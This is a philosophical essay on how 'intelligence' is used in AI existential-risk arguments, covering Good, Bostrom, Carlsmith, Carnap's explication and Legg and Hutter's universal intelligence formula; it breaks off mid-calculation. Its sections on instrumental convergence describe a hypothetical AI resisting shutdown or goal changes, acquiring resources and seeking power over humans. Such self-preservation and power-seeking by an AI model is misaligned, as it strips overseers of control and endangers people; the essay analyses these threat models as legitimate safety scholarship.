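# What "intelligence" should mean in arguments about AI risk

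## Where arguments about AI risk use the word "intelligence"

Several well-known arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) aim to show that people could build machines they would be unable to control, and that human extinction could result. Most of them rest on the claims that machines may become more intelligent than any human being, that greater intelligence would let them build still better machines and achieve their goals, and that it would not by itself make them want what people want. Writers on the subject have not always meant the same thing by "intelligence". Sometimes they mean skill at finding means to an end, and sometimes the whole range of mental abilities, including wisdom.

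*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. If nobody can control such a machine, and its intelligence does not determine its goals, then it may pursue a goal that is fatal to people. The first premise combines several claims, the oldest of which is about machines that design machines.

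### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (listed in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good then proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He imagined a machine good enough for people to set it to work on designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

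Later writers mostly quote a paper from six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the belief that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes three short steps from there:

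1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses every human designer, and could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations of the passage leave out this condition, but Müller and Cannon restore it. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

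In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the process would continue beyond the first better machine, which Good did not spell out. He reasons that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

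Chalmers also distinguishes levels of AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledges that these labels assume intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He accepts that assumption at first, and later offers a version of the argument without it.

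### Agents, goals and existential risk

The rest of the argument concerns what such a machine would do, and writers borrow terms from decision theory to describe it. An agent, loosely, is anything that pursues objectives guided by a model of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a person who wants to travel to New York, and so buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If the traveller is going to see her sister, that may be her final goal. Buying the ticket and waking up early are instrumental goals, which she would drop if her sister moved next door.

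Theorists often write an agent's goals down as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility *U* of each outcome *o* that might result, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

In the classical theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence. One action yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another yields 1,000 with a probability of one in four and otherwise none. The expected utilities are 100 and 250, so the agent takes the second action. A cleverer agent might estimate the probabilities better, or think of a third action worth more than either, but its utility would still be the number of paperclips, because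 the theory takes the utility function *U* as given. Not every version of the risk argument relies on this theory. Carlsmith deliberately avoids treating AI systems as maximizers of a utility function.

Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest example, but an event that left people alive but permanently powerless could also count.

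### Bostrom's two definitions and two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most influential modern form, and he explained "intelligence" in more than one way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Many writers, including Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), take this definition as standard. It compares a system's performance with that of humans, and leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious.

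The book distinguishes several forms such an intellect might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary, describes two. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and people can improve it by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

Bostrom had already used the word in a similarly broad sense in a short essay with the same title as the book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009). He used "intelligence" to mean the "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom.

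*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published between the essay and the book, uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition does not mention wisdom. Bostrom said he chose it because it is the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do.

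The paper sets out two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." On a graph with orthogonal axes, a point's position along one axis does not fix its position along the other. Likewise, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent artificial agent might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or calculating the decimals of pi.

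The "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers will find easy to build or are likely to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the thesis matters to the risk argument because training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

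The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the means. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- staying in existence;
- keeping one's present final goals;
- improving one's own reasoning;
- better technology;
- more resources.

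The agent that calculates pi, for example, will produce no more digits if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and it will produce more if it has more computers. It therefore has reasons to protect itself and to acquire matter and energy, although no programmer gave it those aims. Humans might threaten it, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would stop cooperating if it came to expect more digits from a world without humans.

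In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in this thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Only Goal Pursuit uses the word "intelligent." To get from the first claim to the second, Bostrom relies on the idea that a more intelligent agent is better at seeing which means would really serve its goals, and so more likely to adopt them.

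### The four places

With these pieces in hand, one can lay the argument out so that each use of the word stands by itself:

1. **Threshold.** Machines will reach, and then pass, the human level of intelligence.
2. **Growth.** Intelligence grows by its own use, because intelligent machines can design more intelligent machines.
3. **Control.** Intelligence gives its possessor control over the world.
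4. **Open goals.** Intelligence leaves final goals open.

When instrumental convergence is added to the argument, the conclusion is that people may build something much more powerful than themselves that has reasons to take what people need to live.

In the claim about a threshold, "intelligence" means a quantity, with the human level as the mark to pass. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the picture that usually lies behind this claim, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. Writers put the mark in different places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, reserves that term for AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones".

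In arguments about growth, "intelligence" has to mean more than an amount, because the word names both what makes a machine a good designer and what its designs have more of. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes a "seed AI" that uses its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself. The smarter version does the same, each cycle runs faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. If the property that makes a machine good at design were different from the one its designs gain, the second cycle would not automatically run faster than the first.

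The claim about control treats intelligence as a cause of power, and its supporters usually point to the position of humans among the animals. Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominance to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Carlsmith reports a common version of the argument, which is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because of a difference in intelligence. For this argument to work, "intelligence" has to mean whatever produced cities, mines and particle colliders.

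If "intelligence" included good judgement about what is worth wanting, a high level of intelligence would rule out some final goals. To leave goals open, the concept has to exclude that judgement, as Bostrom's means-ends account does.

Some versions of the argument hardly use the word. Carlsmith's has six premises: that it will become possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that agents that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that do but still look attractive to deploy; that some of these agents will seek power over humans on a large scale; that this will grow until humanity is disempowered; and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Instead of a threshold of intelligence, he uses "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans at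 tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. When he does write "more intelligent", he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly not better at achieving objectives in general. He invites readers who dislike the word to substitute this list of abilities.

### A chess engine, a gifted person and a company

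Everyday speech is at least as loose. Take three remarks, each of which a sensible person might make.

A chess player might say that the program Stockfish is more intelligent than any grandmaster. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Stockfish 17 as better than people at "steering a chessboard" and explains that people cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The player would be referring to something like this skill at chess, not to other abilities such as navigation.

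A teacher who calls one girl more intelligent than her classmates may mean that the girl does well in every subject, that she picks up new subjects with very little practice, or that she has unusually good sense about what is worth doing. These are three different qualities, and none of them would enable her to beat the chess program Stockfish.

An investor remarks that an aircraft manufacturer is more intelligent than any of its employees. The firm can design a whole aircraft, which no single employee could do. This resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although Carlsmith notes that corporations remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a company of machines would not be.

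All three remarks can be true at once because the speakers are ranking things by different properties. A reader who moves from the threshold claim to the claim about open goals could also switch properties without noticing, and Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument contains this unnoticed switch. Which concept of intelligence, if any, should we use in all four places?

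## Two methods for choosing a concept: explication and ameliorative analysis

Dictionaries record how people use "intelligence", and people use it in several ways, so a dictionary can't settle what the word should mean in arguments about AI risk. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which summarize common usage, from working definitions, which specify the usage a researcher wants. Philosophers have developed two methods for choosing a working definition and justifying the choice. The aim of explication, Rudolf Carnap's method, is to find an exact concept that will be useful to a science. Ameliorative analysis, which Sally Haslanger developed for the concepts of gender and race, starts with the question of what people need a concept for.

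### Carnap's explication

Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, explained his method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An explication replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. The philosopher first clarifies the explicandum informally, by picking out one use of the word if it is ambiguous and giving cases where the concept clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. The philosopher then states rules for using the explicatum, ideally a definition, in the terms of the theory that will use it.

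Because the starting point is inexact, Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. One can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether another would be more so. He named four requirements, which a concept can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Similarity.** People can use the explicatum in most of the cases where they have used the explicandum, although Carnap permitted "considerable differences".
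- **Exactness.** The rules for its use are exact enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps scientists to state many general laws, or logicians to state many theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

A definition can meet some of these requirements and not others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. That would be exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition mentions the ability to "understand and learn well", which is close to ordinary usage, but "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence".

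Carnap's standard example is the concept of fish. The older everyday concept covered more or less everything that swims in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The new concept is less similar to the old one than it might be, since it excludes animals that people had confidently called fish. But it is more fruitful, because general statements about how fish breathe or breed hold much more widely without whales, which breathe air and suckle their young. The older concept was not a mistake, and Brun remarks that it is perfectly appropriate for fishmongers.

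Carnap also distinguished three kinds of concept: classificatory ("warm"), comparative ("warmer than") and quantitative (temperature in degrees). He thought quantitative concepts were usually the most fruitful. "Intelligent", "more intelligent than" and IQ form a similar series, and arguments about AI risk differ in which kind of concept they need. Good's argument needs only a comparison between machines and human designers. Chalmers's AI++ needs a measure of distance as well as a ranking, because he defines it by the distance between a human and a mouse.

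But a number is not enough by itself. In a passage Chen quotes, Carnap recalled that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly by describing a test, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and eventually discarded the concept.

### Two meanings of "probability"

Carnap developed this method because he needed a definition of "probability", and scholars had been attacking one another's definitions for years. According to Chen, Carnap looked at what each of them was trying to define. He sorted the many answers, including degree of belief, credibility and relative frequency, into two concepts: probability₁, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and probability₂, how often something happens in the long run.

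A doctor might use both concepts of probability in one conversation. "Thirty per cent of patients recover" states a frequency. "It is ninety per cent probable that a virus causes this disease" doesn't state a frequency, because there is no long run of cases in which a virus sometimes causes the disease and sometimes doesn't. Carnap held that no broader concept covers both, so the supposedly rival definitions of probability were definitions of different concepts, and each concept needed its own explication.

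He later found a similar ambiguity in "confirms", and it shows how an argument can go wrong when a word changes its meaning between steps. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel had drawn an absurd conclusion from some plausible assumptions about evidence. Here is a version of the reasoning:

1. The sight of a wet street confirms that the street is wet.
2. "The street is wet and the moon is made of cheese" implies that the street is wet. Evidence for what a statement implies seems to confirm the statement, as a successful prediction confirms a theory. So the wet street confirms the combined statement.
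3. Whatever confirms a combined statement seems to confirm each of its parts. So the wet street confirms that the moon is made of cheese.

In the same way, anything would confirm anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains how he escaped this result. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* absolutely if it makes *H* likely, so that its probability exceeds some threshold *t*. It confirms *H* incrementally if it makes *H* more likely than it was before:

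$$\text{absolute: } P(H \mid E) > t \qquad\qquad \text{incremental: } P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

Suppose the street has a one in five chance of being wet, and the moon has a one in 10,000 chance of being made of cheese, whatever the weather. Before anyone looks outside, the combined statement has a probability of one in 50,000. Once the street is found to be wet, this rises to one in 10,000, while the probability of a cheese moon stays the same. The second step is therefore correct if "confirms" means "makes more likely", but the combined statement is still very unlikely. The third step is correct only if "confirms" means "makes likely", since each part of a likely statement must be likely too.

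Müller and Cannon see the same kind of switch in the standard argument for AI risk. They find its two premises plausible only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. Carnap's treatment of probability suggests checking the argument by separating the senses of the word, restating every premise with an exact concept in its place, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

### How Wang and Chen define intelligence

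Wang adapts the four requirements to the needs of people who build AI. To be similar enough to ordinary usage, a definition must apply to normal humans without depending on specifically human traits, and it must exclude ordinary programs that sort lists or do arithmetic. To be exact, it should avoid words like "mind" and "wisdom", which are no easier to define. To be fruitful, it should guide the design of a system.

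Wang then sorts existing definitions by how they require a machine to resemble a person. They may require it to have the structure of a human brain, behave like a human, solve the problems humans solve, carry out separate mental functions such as learning and planning, or follow the same general principle as people in turning experience into action. Wang thinks requiring a human brain or human behaviour is too narrow, like defining flying as flying like a bird. He objects that a list of solved problems doesn't explain why some problems require intelligence and others don't. Defining intelligence as a list of separate functions has led researchers to develop each one in isolation, and the results are hard to combine.

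Wang himself looks for a general principle and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this definition, an intelligent system has limited time and memory, has to deal with new tasks that can arrive at any moment, and uses its past experience to do as well as it can. In a survey of experts that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed with this definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight.

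Wang treats adaptation as an attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience counts as adaptive even if later events differ from that experience and it fails. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, recommends giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Arguments about risk would require a larger change, because whether people keep control of a machine depends on what it succeeds in doing.

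Wang's paper also shows that whether superintelligence is possible can depend on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, he writes, machines more intelligent than humans are possible or even inevitable, because technical progress keeps enlarging the machines' set while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles, people who build an intelligent machine have already understood those principles, and the machine will remain comprehensible however powerful it becomes. This second definition therefore excludes superintelligence. Wang would rather call anything beyond intelligence in this sense an "artificial god", which he sees no use in discussing.

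This does not adequately answer worries about control. Programmers understand the principles on which Stockfish chooses its moves, but they still lose to it at chess. If people understood the principles a machine followed but it prevailed in every conflict with them, they would have lost control of it, whether or not it counted as a superintelligence.

Chen wants a definition that allows fair comparisons between humans and machines, and so he adds two questions under the heading of fruitfulness. Can researchers afford to carry out the test? And does a system that does better in the test also do better in similar situations outside it? He examines six candidates:

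| Intelligence as | What Chen says for it | What he says against it |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Very useful in research on humans | It leaves out infants and animals, and developers can train a machine for the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no exact meaning that fits both people and machines |
| Maximizing reward | Simple | It favours greed, or relies on inner rewards that nobody can compare |
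| Adapting to many environments | Simple, and near to a consensus among experts | It lets in bacteria and viruses, and nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Testable, and draws attention to how systems learn | It makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple, testable and fruitful | It makes a weather-forecasting system intelligent |

Chen also objects that learning efficiency assumes unlimited data and computing power, but this is less convincing than some of the other verdicts. François Chollet's definition, which Chen has in mind, measures how much skill a system gains for a given amount of experience, so a system that needs more data to gain the same skill scores lower.

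Chen's own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, builds on the last candidate by requiring that an intelligent being also benefit from its correct predictions. He imagines two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until prices fall, while the other reserves olive presses early and rents them out at a profit when everybody needs one. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent because she gained more from hers. He also separates spontaneous prediction, which people use to plan ahead and revise their expectations, from reactive prediction, such as jumping out of the way of a truck.

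He concludes that the AI agents now widely used in business are not intelligent, because they do not predict spontaneously or have no benefit of their own to pursue. The claim about prediction fits image-labeling programs better than programs that make and revise plans. The claim about benefit may be true, but a machine that seized a power station to achieve a goal its programmers gave it would be dangerous even if it gained nothing for itself.

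Wang and Chen started from the same four requirements but reached different definitions. Carnap's account of explication allows for this, and Wang acknowledges that researchers weight the requirements differently. Wang and Chen also had different purposes, since Wang wanted an aim for a research programme and Chen wanted a fair comparison. Neither was looking for the concept needed for an argument about losing control of machines.

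### Ameliorative analysis

Haslanger's method makes these purposes explicit. In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), she asked what the point of having concepts of gender and race is, whether the purposes behind them are legitimate, and which concepts would best serve the legitimate ones. She wanted a concept of gender that would help people understand and fight injustice. So she proposed that to be a woman is, roughly, to occupy a subordinate social position because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She knew that most speakers would not define "woman" this way.

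In later papers Haslanger distinguished three concepts that may be associated with one word. The manifest concept is the one people think they are using, the operative concept is the one their practice actually follows, and the target concept is the one they ought to use, given their purposes. For example, a school's staff may say that a parent is a biological mother or father, but send letters for "parents" to whoever looks after the child. Similarly, an AI company's managers might say that intelligence is general mental ability, but rank their models by tests of programming and mathematics. Someone who knew only the manifest concept would then misunderstand the company's claim that a new model was more intelligent.

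An ameliorative analysis of intelligence would have to ask what people have used the concept for. According to Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, they have used it to justify some people's domination of others. He traces this use through patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism, and suggests that it may be affecting debates about AI in five ways:

- Some of the debate continues to treat intelligence as a fetish.
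- The same attitude affects diversity in the technology industry.
- Certain hopes for AI carry on an old idea of technology as the mastery of nature.
- People associate intelligence with the professional class, and this misdirects their concerns about AI.
- People equate intelligence with dominance, and this encourages fears of superintelligence.

The last of these bears directly on the claim that intelligence brings control over the world. If rulers spent centuries saying that they ruled because they were more intelligent, their descendants may find it obvious that a more intelligent machine would rule too. That would explain why the claim seems plausible, but it would not show that the claim is false, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. It would mean that the apparent obviousness of the claim is only weak evidence for it, and that the claim needs other evidence.

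Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, go further and argue that no definition of intelligence could be free of values. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines the concept or designs a way to measure it has to make choices about what is desirable.

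Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such choices in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that rivals human intelligence in all areas. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee. A machine might pass one of these tests and fail the other, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the decision to count or ignore physical tasks as a judgement about which tasks have value. They also point out that leaving consciousness and other human-like processes out of the concept affects which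 research attracts investment.

They do not regard these values as a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and let more of those affected help choose them. A concept that involves values can still be measured. Health is a thick concept too, yet doctors can find out whether a patient has a fever. Once somebody has chosen to count economically valuable work, it is a question of fact whether a particular machine outperforms people at most of it.

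### Does a new concept change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson raised the best-known objection to explication in 1963. He thought that offering an exact replacement to somebody puzzled by an everyday concept was "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". A person who worries about machines cleverer than people might make the same objection to a researcher who answers with a theorem about expected reward.

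According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of everyday language, and that a problem that disappears when stated more precisely was never a real problem. He added that there is no sharp border between everyday and scientific language, since precision has grown gradually, and that people could have grown up speaking very differently.

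Haslanger faces a sharper form of the objection because she revises words that people use to describe themselves. She answered that a revised concept can fairly keep the old word if it still serves the word's central purpose, such as explaining the main phenomena that people used it to pick out. Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), argues that two people can talk about the same topic even when their words don't apply to exactly the same things. For example, a whaler who calls whales fish and a zoologist who denies it are having a real disagreement. But Cappelen doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean. If he is right, a researcher who redefines "intelligence" on the first page of a paper cannot count on readers to set aside its old meaning.

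Catarina Dutilh Novaes compared the two methods in 2020 and found that they have much in common. Both revise concepts instead of merely analysing them, and she argues that both can serve social reform. Her argument fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Carnap, who hoped that better concepts would help people decide how to arrange their lives and societies. The methods differ more in what they consider, since Carnap's requirements concern how a concept works inside a theory, whereas Haslanger also asks who uses the concept and how its use affects people.

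Strawson's objection is weaker than it looks when applied to arguments about AI risk. The conclusion of these arguments is that people may lose control of machines and die or become powerless, which can be stated without the word "intelligence". A researcher can therefore replace the word throughout the premises and still be discussing the same danger, as long as the same conclusion follows.

The objection does apply to evidence. If intelligence is whatever humans have more of than chimpanzees, the position of humans among the animals may support the claim that intelligence brings control. If a researcher then redefines intelligence as, say, the ability to compress data, the same evidence supports the claim only if that ability put humans in that position, and someone would have to show that it did.

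### One word and several purposes

Both methods involve judging a concept by how well it serves its purpose, and purposes can conflict. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will replace office workers may find OpenAI's definition convenient, because statisticians already count jobs and wages. In a public debate about what AI is for, the same definition could do harm by encouraging people to think that raising children or caring for a sick relative takes less intelligence than paid work. A concept that citizens had worked out together might suit that debate better but be too complex to measure.

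The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different explications of one concept can coexist, in different contexts or for different purposes. Biologists and fishmongers can easily use different concepts of fish because they seldom need to make decisions together. Forecasters, engineers, voters and lawmakers all use the word "intelligence" and do need to make decisions together, so it matters more that each says which concept they mean.

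### The four tests

The purpose of an argument about AI risk is to find out whether people are about to build something that they cannot control, early enough for them to do something about it. For that purpose, the two methods suggest four tests of a concept of intelligence:

1. It keeps one meaning in all the premises of an argument.
2. It does not settle a disputed premise by definition.
3. People can measure it on real systems.
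4. It predicts effects that matter for safety.

Similarity to everyday usage is not on the list because the argument's conclusion does not depend on what "intelligence" means in everyday speech. A concept far from ordinary usage may confuse the public, which is a reason to give it another name. Carnap used simplicity only to choose between concepts that otherwise do about equally well, and it can keep that role here.

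Exactness requires keeping one meaning throughout an argument, and the wet street example shows what happens when the meaning changes. The test is to replace the word "intelligence" with its definition in every premise. If the definition is skill at chess, machines have certainly passed the human level, and that skill plainly doesn't determine their final goals. But being better at chess doesn't make a machine better at designing machines, so the claim about growth fails. Someone who defended the claim about the threshold with chess and the claim about growth with engineering would be using two concepts.

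The demand not to settle disputes by definition comes from asking what the argument is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related point about AGI. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition is a bad way to answer it. If "intelligence" meant whatever gives its possessor power, the claim about control would be true by definition and would tell us nothing about machines. A definition that included wisdom would come close to making the claim about open goals false by definition. But engineers might still build a machine that planned brilliantly and had no wisdom, and it would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. Every definition makes some sentences trivially true, which does no harm unless the two sides are arguing about one of those sentences.

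Measurement matters because the claims about a threshold and about growth concern amounts. A concept fails this test if nobody could tell whether this year's system has more of it than last year's. Chen's complaints about adaptation and reward concern measurement, since researchers cannot test a system in every possible environment and have no scale for comparing a person's inner satisfaction with a machine's reward signal. Measurability is a matter of degree, because a concept that nobody can measure exactly may still allow a useful estimate.

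The last test is Carnap's fruitfulness, which here means that the concept should help predict what people need to know in advance, such as whether a system could design a better successor, deceive its operators or resist being switched off. A concept can be measured exactly and still fail this test. Chen notes that researchers have built AI specifically to solve IQ-test problems. A high score from such a program is no guide to its other abilities, so the score, like the quantities that psychologists discarded, would be exact but unrelated to anything else.

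Defining intelligence as power would fail the test about definitions, and it would not help a concept pass this one. Power predicts itself perfectly, but a prediction is useful only if people can make it before the event. A thermometer helps a cook because it shows how hot the oil is before it catches fire. In the same way, a concept of intelligence can warn people about a machine only if they can find out how intelligent the machine is before they see how it uses that intelligence.

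## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have made the most thorough attempt to turn intelligence into a quantity that applies to every kind of system. They surveyed some 70 definitions and found that many describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduced these common features to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

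Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a similar definition in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls machines intelligent to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Russell judges a machine by its own objectives, however few, so a chess program can do very well by his definition. It does badly by Legg and Hutter's, which requires success at many different goals. Both definitions describe instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to goals, whatever those goals are.

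### The formula

Legg and Hutter then turned their sentence into a number, which they call universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, a rule that selects its next action given everything that has happened so far, and μ stands for an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it gets. One of their examples is an environment that accepts two actions, "up" and "down", and gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. Each possible reward is half the one before. An agent that always chooses "up" gets nothing, one that chooses at random can expect about half of the available reward, and one that alternates gets all of it.

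*V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. The set *E* contains every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These include chess, mazes and, as far as anyone knows, a simulation of the physical world.

*K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a record of a trillion coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself that can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

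Simple environments get more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter also wanted to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation of what they have seen. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

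*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Some uneven weighting is necessary, though. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state. He proved that if all such environments of the same size get equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because the past of such an environment, on average, carries no information about its future.

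Because *V* is an expectation and the sum covers many environments, luck has little effect on the score. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the 13th, when he shoots anyone who says yes. Someone who failed to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it would bring more reward in most environments that had looked the same up to that point.

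The formula puts simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude program that only records which actions have led to reward, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

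Legg and Hutter's formula remains influential as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence with "Universal AI" at its far end. But it explains superintelligence by comparison with people, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The formula could not have provided this threshold, because nobody knows where humans fall on its scale. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain specializes in handling information from the human senses. Claims that machines will pass the human level of universal intelligence therefore lack a measured human level for comparison.

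### Two agents, three environments

The choice of reference machine can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments (a coin game, a maze and a card game) and two reference machines, U and W. The shortest programs for these environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively on U, and 1, 3 and 4 bits on W. (Real programs would be longer.)

| | Coin game | Maze | Card game |
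|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight on machine U | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Weight on machine W | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

On machine U, agent B is more intelligent:

$$\Upsilon_U(A) = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 \qquad \Upsilon_U(B) = 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875$$

On machine W, agent A is more intelligent:

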